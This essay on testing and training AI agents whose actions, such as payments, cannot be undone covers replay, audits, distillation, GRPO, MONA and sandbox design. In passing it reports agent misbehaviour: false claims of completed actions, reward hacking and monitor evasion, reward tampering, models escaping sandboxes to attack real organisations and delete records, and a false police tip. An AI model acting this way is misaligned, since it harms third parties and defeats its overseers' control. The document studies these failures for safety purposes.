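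This can identify the wrong step as the mistake, because a new decision at one step leads to new decisions at every later step. Suppose an agent opens an email, accepts the forged bank details in it, and pays. If the agent accepts such details only 30% of the time, re-running from either the first step or the second avoids the loss in 70% of runs, even though opening the email wasn't the mistake. Re-running from the payment avoids it in almost none. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still makes a clear difference, after which the agent is committed to the bad outcome.

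Some failures require two mistakes. If the company overpays only when one subagent misreads the invoice and another misses the mismatch with the order, correcting either answer would have prevented the loss, so each seems entirely responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every combination of the other steps. Here it assigns half to each subagent. The tests of both methods used small artificial models with causes planted in advance, and excluded real tools with side effects.

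### What a fair comparison requires

In a substitution test, the developer attributes any difference between two runs to the changed answer. This is justified only if the developer has recorded the whole input, can restore the state of the world, can re-run without lasting effects, and can tell a real difference from chance.

Ordinary logs often don't record enough to resume a task from the middle. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could not resume failed multi-agent tasks from the logs of two earlier studies, because the agents' messages alone were not enough. They had to run the tasks again and save a checkpoint at each step.

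A restored state can also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 states of a simulated environment from snapshots with identical digital fingerprints, and had a fixed script continue each run in place of a model. When the simulated tools failed at random 5% of the time, 9 of the restored runs differed from the original. At a 20% failure rate, 20 did. The snapshots omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. Five copies restored from one snapshot always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem. Saving the position made every restored run match the original. But all the runs received the same final grade, so the experiment doesn't show that such differences affect results.

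*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) re-ran the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With reconstructed settings, 42 runs reproduced the original outputs, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each step raised this to 68. In one case, two reconstructions matched on all these checks, but an identical password-reset request then changed their databases differently.

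For nodes that act, the trace is the greater obstacle. Running the orchestrator again with the corrected amount and a live payment tool would send the supplier another $1,020. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids this by testing agents in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where refunds and emails are only data that the software can restore.

They also measured how often a failed run recovers by luck. When they restored failed runs to a random step and repeated the agent's own action there, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. When they test a correction, they therefore subtract the success rate of unchanged re-runs from the same step. Setting the sampling temperature to zero doesn't remove this variation. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, continued coding runs with the same model at temperature zero. One model took a different path in more than 90% of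 the continuations, and another did so in about half.

A standard formula gives the number of runs a comparison needs. To tell a 90% success rate from a 70% one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.7)² ≈ 59 runs,

or 118 in total. Telling 90% from 80% takes about 197 per version. In the invoice task, the price of 118 runs depends heavily on the job:

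| Job | Can the developer restore the starting state? | Does a re-run leave a trace? | What 118 runs involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Yes, from the saved file | No | 118 short model calls |
| Check the ledger | Yes, if old versions exist | Not if it reads a saved copy | 118 short model calls, though live lookups would exceed a limit of 100 an hour |
| Pay the supplier | No | Yes | $141,600 in payments |
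| Email the supplier | No | Yes | 118 emails to the same person |

The developer can still test the orchestrator's decision to pay, as long as each re-run ends with a proposal. But proposals can't show how the bank or the supplier would have responded to a different action.

### Finding the step that ruined a run

Researchers have used substitution mainly to explain failed runs. It takes less computation to have a model read the transcript and name the mistake, but the model may not name the cause. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted two coding agents from intermediate points in their failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each. When four leading models labelled steps in these runs as mistakes, 66% of the labels fell on steps where the chance of success did not drop.

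*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used replay to produce better labels. It collected runs from six multi-agent frameworks on six datasets covering coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks. For each failed run, a model with access to the correct solution corrected each action in turn and re-ran the steps after it. The earliest step whose correction led to success counted as the decisive error. The paper also inserted errors into successful runs and kept the ones that then failed. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which the paper used to train a small model to identify the faulty agent and step from the log alone.

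They tested it on Who&When, a separate benchmark of multi-agent failures with human labels. Given the correct solution, the model identified the right agent in about 69% of cases. It identified the right step in 21% of the hand-crafted cases and 43% of the automated ones, compared with 17% and 41% for Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the general models. Without the solution, Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly ahead on the automated cases.

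The human labels are uncertain too. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 cases from the benchmark and doubted the label in 14, most often because the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. They also found failures that any of several edits could repair, so a run may have no single faulty step.

They instead tested each diagnosis by editing the orchestrator's plan, or its instructions to a subagent, at the suspected step and re-running the task three times from there. A team of agents that could browse the web succeeded in 18% of the re-runs on the harder questions and 28% on an easier set. A second team, working on mathematics problems, succeeded in 49% of its re-runs. On the web tasks, 29% to 67% of the diagnoses remained inconclusive, often because a subagent couldn't carry out the new instruction.

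Ma and colleagues counted a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of the three re-runs succeeded. A run with a 30% chance of recovering by itself would pass that test 22% of the time, so luck may account for some of the confirmed diagnoses. Canale and Soulis, who subtract luck, still found a large effect. On 62 failures that agents had repeated consistently, the best of 13 models replaced a single action and raised the success rate by 51 percentage points.

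### Estimating from old records

With live payments, a company can sometimes learn about a different policy without any new runs. It needs an agent that made its choices partly at random, and a record of the probability of each choice. Statisticians call this off-policy estimation. Its simplest form, importance weighting, gives more weight to logged actions that the new policy would take more often:

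estimated success rate = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ,

where rᵢ is 1 if logged action i turned out well and 0 if it didn't, and the weight wᵢ is the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's.

Suppose 1,000 invoices arrived with changed bank details. The old agent paid at once with probability 0.8 and phoned the supplier first with probability 0.2. The company wants to know how an agent that phones first with probability 0.9 would have done.

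| Action | Logged cases | Turned out well | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 800 | 760 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 | 95 |
| Phone first | 200 | 198 | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 | 891 |

The estimate is (95 + 891) / 1,000 = 98.6%, compared with 95.8% for the old agent. It is less precise than an estimate from 1,000 new cases would be, because it depends mostly on the 200 phone calls. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is about 246.

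If the old agent had always paid at once, the formula would have no data on the phone calls the new agent makes 90% of the time. With the same 95% success rate for immediate payments, it would return 9.5%. Long tasks are also a problem because the weights for successive decisions multiply. With five independent decisions like this one in each run, 1,000 logged runs would have an effective sample size below one.

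Gonuguntla points out that language models make both problems worse. Agents take many steps, and they can word an action in so many ways that the old model may almost never have produced the new model's text. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested importance weighting on 4,961 chat prompts and found that it ranked pairs of policies correctly only 38% of the time. Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80% of the data, but accuracy rose only to 47%. Generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked 94% of pairs correctly.

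Weighting may still work for a choice among a few tools. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies it to a health coach's choices of tool and style. The paper approximates the original probabilities with a model fitted to the logs, and its estimates cover single turns, not the long-run effect of a policy. Even a good estimate describes an average over many cases, so the company can't use it to determine what would have happened with invoice 4471.

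### Auditing a random sample

An audit doesn't require a second run. A person reads the record of what the agent saw and decided, and judges the decision. This works as well for a payment as for a reading, because the record remains after the money has gone. The company doesn't have to restore anything, but it does need a complete record and a large enough sample.

Christiano's version for learning systems is called counterfactual oversight. After the system makes a decision, software chooses at random whether a person will label that case, and the labelled cases become training data. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains why the choice has to be unpredictable. If the system can't tell which cases a person will label, its behaviour in those cases can't differ detectably from its behaviour in the rest. A company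 that audited only payments above $1,000 would have no such assurance about smaller payments.

Dai adds that the system's output must not influence the label. This is harder to ensure once the system has acted, because an auditor who sees a thank-you note from the supplier may assume the payment was right. The auditor should therefore get the record as it stood before the payment and write down a decision before seeing the agent's.

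The guarantee is weak for rare mistakes. Suppose the company audits a random 1% of 10,000 payments and finds nothing wrong with those 100. It can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the payments were bad, which still allows almost 300 bad payments. If ten were bad, the audit would miss all of them about 90% of the time. An audit also finds a bad payment only after the money has gone. Retraining may then prevent a repeat, so audits suit low-stakes decisions.

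Dai also warns that the system may behave badly while adjusting to a new kind of input, and that training may produce a model with some aim other than a low error on the current case. In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objected that grading is a physical process that the system might influence. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, won't optimize for such tampering, and that the risk is part of the problem of what aims a model acquires in training. The objection is stronger when the system has tools, because an agent that can edit files and send email could change the record or write to the auditor. The company therefore has to keep its records out of the agent's reach.

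### Predicting the verdict before acting

A verdict can prevent a bad payment only if it comes before the payment. Christiano proposed a way to get verdicts in time without a person reviewing every decision, called a human in the counterfactual loop. Whenever the system needs feedback, it always predicts what a person would say if consulted, and uses that prediction to decide what to do. With a small probability, such as 0.001%, it also consults the person, whose answer may arrive long after the decision.

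If the person is consulted on 0.001% of decisions, a million decisions lead to ten consultations on average. At half an hour each, that takes five hours instead of 500,000. The person can also spend much longer on a case than they could if a supplier were waiting for payment. Their answers provide training data and a test of the predictions.

In the invoice task, the system would predict whether the finance manager, given time to investigate, would approve the payment. If it predicted an objection, it would not pay. This check works for irreversible actions because it happens before the action is taken.

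How well this check works then depends on the predictor. With a very accurate one, most of the remaining mistakes would be ones the manager would also have made. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 invoices are forged and the manager would object to all 10. If the predictor correctly predicts 90% of these objections and wrongly predicts an objection to 2% of the genuine invoices, the check stops nine forged invoices, lets one through and delays payment on about 200 genuine ones.

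The coin provides few examples of such rare cases. Even if it came up heads 1% of the time, there would be only about a 10% chance that the 100 or so consultations included any of the ten forgeries. Christiano expected a capable system to predict objections from related evidence. For example, someone who hears a colleague ask for care with some boxes can predict an objection to dropping them without having seen a box dropped. A weaker system would have to consult people more often, though many similar systems could share the people's answers.

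Canale and Soulis tested a closely related skill, in which models judged actions themselves instead of predicting a person's verdict. Five models monitored 87 simulated runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. The models saw each irreversible action before it took effect and could replace one action per run. On the failing runs, they raised the success rate by 31 to 46 points over unchanged re-runs. They also interrupted between one and eight of the 25 successful runs, with almost no effect on the results.

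Four of these models had also diagnosed the same 62 failures afterwards, knowing that the runs had failed. For three of them, the scores with hindsight and as a live supervisor did not differ significantly. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45 points with hindsight but only 31 as a live supervisor, the lowest of the five. It tended to step in early and have the agent read another document, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. A company that chose its supervisor by how well it diagnosed past failures could therefore choose badly.

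Scoring a supervisor also requires a substitution test to find out what would have happened without the intervention. Canale and Soulis could find out by restoring each simulated run, but a company that blocks a live payment may never learn whether the payment would have gone wrong.

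## Distillation when producing a training target changes the world

Iterated amplification needs a very large number of training targets. In the 2018 experiment, Christiano and colleagues queried a hand-written algorithm, which stood in for the human, between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. That was enough for the helper model, H′, to learn to split questions and combine answers. Learning the tasks themselves took far more data. The comparison model needed tens of millions of true answers, and X needed somewhat more training steps than that model.

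X's targets came from runs in which H′ and copies of X answered a question together, with 3 to 10 calls to each model per run. The software trained on each question and answer about ten times before discarding the pair. At that rate, 20 million training examples would require about 2 million runs. In 2018 these runs used only computing time. If each run paid a $1,200 invoice, the company would spend $2.4 billion to train one model. The earliest runs would also be the worst, because X started by answering at random.

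The design also assumed that questions were independent. X read each context (such as a graph) once and then answered many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. This shortcut works only if no answer changes the context.

### What the targets leave out

When nodes act, running the group can make the targets it produces out of date. Suppose the group receives the request "settle this invoice" ten times for each invoice. On the first run it pays, and on the other nine it finds the payment in the ledger and answers "already paid". Every target was right when the group produced it. But a model that sees only the request will learn to answer "already paid" nine times out of ten, even when nobody has paid.

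Targets also changed during the 2018 experiment, but newer answers were usually better because X was improving. Here the targets change because the world has changed. The right answer depends on the state of the ledger, which the question omits and has to include.

Another problem is that an acting node turns (q, w) into (a, w′), but distillation in the 2018 paper trains X only on the question q and the answer a. That is enough for a question about a graph, where only the answer is wanted. When the task is to make a payment, however, a is a sentence such as "Paid, reference 88213", and X can learn to write such sentences with invented references without ever calling the bank.

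Agents with tools already make false reports. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the databases of simulated companies. In 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, the agent claimed to have completed an action that hadn't happened. This fell to 3% in telecom, where a simulated customer could check the result. Model judges were poor at spotting the false reports, with none scoring above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using them to filter training data would therefore leave many false reports in place.

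Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. Requiring agents to use subagents increased the number of files they covered, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading. A developer who trained a model on such agents' final answers would be training it on false reports from the start.

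Training on actions avoids this problem, because the model has to call the payment tool. But the model may lose the checks that came before the call. Suppose the company has already paid 1% of the invoices it receives. The group checks the ledger and pays only the other 99%. A model trained to go straight from invoice to action learns that "pay" is right 99% of the time, and will pay almost all the duplicates too. With pure questions, X can skip the subquestions because it may find another route to the same answer, but it can't work out what is in the ledger by reasoning about an invoice.

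Training on whole transcripts keeps the checks, unless the developer's selection of transcripts removes them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) distinguishes filtering runs by outcome from checking how the agent proceeded. In this example, runs that skip the ledger still succeed 99% of the time, so filtering by outcome would rarely remove them.

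In *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), a model judged transcripts from a customer-service benchmark and found violations, such as bypassing a required policy check or misstating a policy, in 27% to 78% of successful runs. Many violations concerned what the agent told the customer, so the share of runs with a skipped check is probably smaller.

A student model may also fail to learn checks that are in the transcripts. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) points out that a teacher's transcripts show it checking its own work, while the student will have to check work with different mistakes in it. It proposes letting the student make an attempt, then having the teacher take over to verify and repair it. For a payment, the teacher would have to take over before the money is sent.

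A student's success doesn't prove that it has learned the teacher's procedure. In a case study of one distilled coding agent, *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that the agent's successful runs shared only about a fifth of the teacher's tool signatures.

### A model that treats its own actions as evidence

A model that perfectly imitates complete transcripts can still go wrong if the expert knew something the transcripts leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained only on the expert's choices and their results learns that whichever box someone opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the real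 chance is one half.

The same thing can happen with invoices. Suppose 10% of invoices with new bank details are forged. The finance manager recognizes the forgeries from phone calls that nobody records, and pays only the genuine invoices. A model trained on the records can't tell forged invoices from genuine ones, so it pays a random 90% of these invoices. A week after one payment, the supplier writes that no money has arrived. Suppose such a reminder follows 5% of payments on genuine invoices and 90% of payments on forged ones.

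If the model treats its own decision to pay as evidence, it concludes that the invoice can't be forged, because the manager never paid a forged one. No reminder can change that conclusion. But the model made the payment without knowing what the manager would have known, so the payment says nothing about the invoice. The correct probability of forgery is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%.

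In general, let θ be what the expert knew, a the action and o the later observation. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) marks an intervention, meaning the model chose the action itself without knowing θ. This removes the term P(a | θ), which describes how the expert's knowledge affected the expert's choice. The model can still learn about θ from the effects of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action.

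Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert being imitated pulled the best arm 60% of the time. A model that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

Their remedy is to let the model act during training, have the expert show what they would have done at that point, and train the model towards the expert's choice. The model's action stays in the history as an intervention. With a live payment tool, however, this means letting a partly trained model pay suppliers.

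The problem disappears if the transcript contains everything that influenced the expert. This was the case in the 2018 experiment, where H′ saw the same questions and answers as the algorithm it imitated. In the invoice task, the manager would have to record what each phone call revealed.

### Comparing several attempts from one starting point

Reinforcement learning doesn't give a model answers to imitate. The model tries things, and training makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. A common method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, the method computes its advantage,

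Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / s,

where R̄ is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and that of the others less likely.

*ROSE* (2026) explains that each attempt in a group gets its own environment, and that all the environments start in the same state. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains educational agents, makes eight attempts at each task from identical copies of the starting workspace. With four tasks per update and 250 updates, the total is 8,000 attempts.

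Suppose eight equally careful attempts at the invoice task share one live ledger instead. The first pays, and the other seven find the payment and rightly decline to pay again. If the reward is 1 for making the payment and 0 otherwise, the first attempt has an advantage of about 2.47 and each of the others about −0.35. Training would then discourage seven correct decisions because of the order in which the attempts ran. If the reward instead depends on whether the supplier has received exactly one payment, all eight attempts earn 1. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from these attempts.

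Identical starting states don't make the comparison entirely fair, because a tool may fail in one attempt but not in another. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, gave all the attempts in a group the same schedule of random failures. In a simulated back office, this raised the final success rate by 5.1 percentage points on average over three pairs of training runs. The method missed Sakib's main preregistered criterion, so the benefit is uncertain.

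*Belayer* (2026), a recovery system for this kind of training, uses checkpoints that, like those of other agent systems, don't cover remote services the agent can change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) accordingly tells developers never to train an agent with real side effects on the live system, because training encourages it to try actions nobody anticipated. The agent can try actions on simulated tools instead. *DynaWeb* (2026), for instance, trains web agents largely on runs generated by a learned model of the web.

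An agent trained where mistakes are recoverable may mainly get better at recovering. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a small model before and after GRPO training by having both versions choose actions in the same situations. The trained version chose better in only 46.8% of situations in coding and 42.8% in a simple grid game. Just after an inserted mistake, those figures were 67.3% and 65.7%. Zhu and colleagues warn that this is a particular concern for financial and database operations. An agent could succeed more often in testing and still be just as likely as before to send a wrong payment.

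Some developers train models on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards. The company can't repeat a user's session from the same starting point, so it averages over a very large number of sessions. It can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

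The model also found ways to exploit the reward. At first, the software ignored sessions with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company corrected both problems. A user can usually reject or revert a bad edit, which makes live training much safer for code than for payments.

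### Training on proposals and logs

Letting only the root act is one way to collect targets safely. The group receives a record and returns a proposal, such as "pay $1,200 to the account ending 0932", and the model learns to make the same proposal. Generating two million proposals uses only computing time. Because the record includes the ledger's contents, the right proposal for that record doesn't change when someone later pays. The program that carries out proposals adds the bank's receipt to the record, so the model doesn't report the payment itself. That program can also refuse any payment whose record lacks a ledger check, so the model can't drop the check unnoticed.

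The developer still needs realistic records to train on. A model that has to handle a rejected transfer needs examples of the bank's replies, and these must come from past payments or simulated tools.

Logs are the obvious source of training data. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) builds training runs for agents that operate graphical interfaces from static recordings. The model generates several actions at each recorded step, and the software chains them into candidate runs, then cuts each run at the first action that doesn't match the expert's closely enough. This can exclude a good action the expert didn't take.

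Logs also cover only the situations that the original agent or expert reached, and a student's own decisions soon lead it to others. If the student phones a supplier whom the expert paid without calling, the log doesn't contain the supplier's answer. Splicing in another log that begins with a phone call is unsafe, because that expert may have phoned for a reason the log omits. Ortega and colleagues stress that collecting more logs won't solve this. The developer has to make assumptions about what the experts knew, and how to build those into training was still an open problem in 2021.

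### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

A reward that doesn't depend on an action's outcome can be assigned before anyone carries out the action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a method that uses such rewards, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers don't want.

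Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to high rewards later, including actions that make later evaluations easier to pass. MONA trains each action only on its own reward,

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer. This puts the idea of an approval-directed agent into a form that developers can train.

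Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

| Setting | What ordinary reinforcement learning taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests and then code that must pass them | Write correct but very simple tests, then poor code that passes | Write better code, as measured by separate tests, while earning a lower training reward |
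| A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on it | Hide the nationality in the tone of the summary and use it in the decision | Decide about as well as possible without the nationality |
| An agent in a grid should push one block into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two blocks | Push in one block |

In the loan task, a monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning evaded it by summarizing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It did this because the artificial data favoured the Welsh applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality, that agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

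The approval must not depend on what actually happens. In another version of the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking its decision, and the agent again learned to hide the nationality in the summary. An overseer can spend much longer on an estimate than the agent spends acting, and could even commission a research project.

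MONA only partly solves the problem of irreversible actions. The overseer can score a payment before it happens, but to practise the step after the payment, the agent needs a situation in which the money has gone, which again has to come from a log or a simulation. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping each step well below the size that could do unacceptable harm, but a developer can't divide a bank transfer into smaller steps like this.

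The method may also reduce performance somewhat, since the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended it only for future systems, because people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in the systems of the time.

### When a close imitation is not close enough

All these methods can produce a model that is nearly as good as its teacher on average but much worse in practice. Training usually scores decisions one at a time and averages the scores. That average is linear in the policy, which is the model's probability of taking each action in each situation. The company's goal may not be linear, because the value of one action can depend on the others.

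Suppose a company has one subagent that pays by bank transfer and another that pays by card. In the training transcripts, human experts paid half the invoices each way and never paid one twice, but the transcripts don't show how they chose. Trained separately, each subagent learns to pay half the time, exactly matching its share of the transcripts. If they then decide independently, both will pay a quarter of the invoices and neither will pay another quarter. With p and q as their probabilities of paying, the chance that the supplier receives exactly one payment is

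p(1 − q) + q(1 − p),

which is 50% when both are one half. The experts managed 100%.

Feedback on one subagent at a time may not fix this. When q is one half, the expression equals one half for any value of p, so changing only the first subagent has no effect. Training against catastrophic decisions can also fail to fix the problem, because a judge who sees only one of the payments will find nothing wrong with it.

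Giving important decisions more weight in training helps when the developer knows which ones they are, but a decision's importance can depend on what has already happened. One wrong character can crash a working program but may make no difference in one that already crashes. A developer can fix the program and run it again, so a model that writes code has many chances to correct such errors, whereas after a double payment the company has to ask for its money back.

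The simple remedy for these two subagents is to have one node choose the payment method for each invoice, but the developer has to know in advance that the two actions are linked.

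## Does a sandbox restore re-runnability?

Developers who can't let an agent practise on real suppliers can give it a sandbox, an isolated copy of the company's systems that they can reset. Nothing the agent does there should affect anything outside it. In a good sandbox, an agent could pay the same $1,200 invoice 118 times and find the full balance in the account each time.

Let S be the set of states the sandbox can be in. If the sandbox is sealed, an acting node inside it reads and changes only that state:

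h : Q × S → Δ(A × S).

If the developer resets the sandbox to the same starting state, s₀, before each run, the question and s₀ form a complete recorded input, and the run makes no lasting changes. From outside, the whole run is a pure node, even though the agent inside is spending simulated money. The run's answer can include the sandbox's altered state, such as a ledger with a new entry.

Developers usually want more than this, because they hope to learn how the agent would act outside. The full case for sandboxes rests on four premises:

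| Premise | What it requires | A failure in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Complete state | Everything that affects the run is inside, and a reset restores it | The ledger resets, but the count of lookups used this hour doesn't |
| No leaks | Nothing the agent does inside reaches the outside | A test email goes to the real supplier |
| Faithful copy | The tools respond as the real ones would | The simulated bank accepts an account number that a real bank would reject |
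| Same behaviour | The agent acts as it would outside | The agent skips the ledger check because it thinks the money is fake |

A run is re-runnable if the sandbox's state is complete and there are no leaks. The other two premises determine whether the run is informative. An agent can pay a badly simulated supplier a thousand times without risk, but its developer may learn very little about real payments.

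### How developers build the copy

For files and programs, the usual tool is a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. A container starts from a read-only image and writes each change to a thin layer on top. Deleting the layer and starting again from the image restores the original files, usually within seconds. Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let an agent escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds another barrier.

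Databases can branch similarly. A new branch points to the same stored pages as the original, and the database copies a page only when a run changes it. Suppose the company's ledger takes up 200 GB, in pages of 8 KB, and each test run changes 50 pages. Full copies for 118 runs would need 23.6 TB, but 118 branches would need about 47 MB of extra space.

Neither method automatically resets everything that matters. If the sandbox uses the real clock, an invoice that was due tomorrow in the first run may be overdue by the hundredth. The developer can fix this by including the time in s₀. The snapshots that Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested similarly left out the position in a sequence of random numbers.

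Some tools belong to other companies, so the developer has no program to copy. A language model can simulate such a tool instead. It receives the tool's description, the earlier calls and some hidden facts about the scenario, then writes a reply that the tool might have given. This makes it easy to arrange rare events, such as a bank rejecting a transfer after first accepting it. But the model's replies may contradict a payment it confirmed ten calls earlier, or approve a request that a bank would refuse. A developer can reduce such errors by keeping the balances in an ordinary program and using the model only to write the messages.

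*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that had known ways to cheat. Anthropic then tested the model in scenarios where another language model simulated every tool call. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

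Simulation made the experiment possible, since running it with real tools would have been reckless. The results allow a comparison between models under the same conditions, but they don't establish how often any of them would attack a real company, because the researchers had no matching set of real runs. Evidence from actual incidents suggests that behaviour in simulation and on real systems can differ greatly. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as its models had since shown on real systems.

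### When the sandbox leaks

Those incidents happened in four security exercises, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted records. Resetting the exercise would not have restored those records.

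Finding the leaks also took a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It later scanned roughly 481 million, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. A developer who assumes that a sandbox is sealed may have no reason to look for leaks.

Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers, before every evaluation, to verify the isolation and have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. It also asks them to confirm that each task can be solved, since an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere.

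Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers milder cases, some on US government websites, that Anthropic judged to have had minimal real-world impact. In one case, described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an unreleased model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A faithful copy would have to reproduce the confirmation steps correctly, but on a live site the mistake had already taken effect.

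On July 18, Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about the murder, it filled in the form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and notified the police on October 7.

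A designer might have classified filling in a web form as harmless because it deletes nothing and costs nothing. Here the spam filter contained the damage, which was luck rather than part of the evaluation's design.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, it also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. In the company's tests, its new detection tools blocked all the reported cases. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result gives limited assurance about new ones.

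OpenAI has made a similar change to training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* introduces an "offline world", a saved version of the web where models can learn to browse, search and use applications. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* reports that it contains a search index, copies of pages and a message board. A saved page can show a contact form, but unless someone builds a program to answer it, the agent won't learn what happens after it presses "send".

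On September 20, 2026, a model training in an environment meant to be offline also gained limited internet access by exploiting an error in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access. The company also built a central control that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An agent with a payment tool could still send many transfers in that time.

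During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for weaknesses. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company reported that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines, but no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors.

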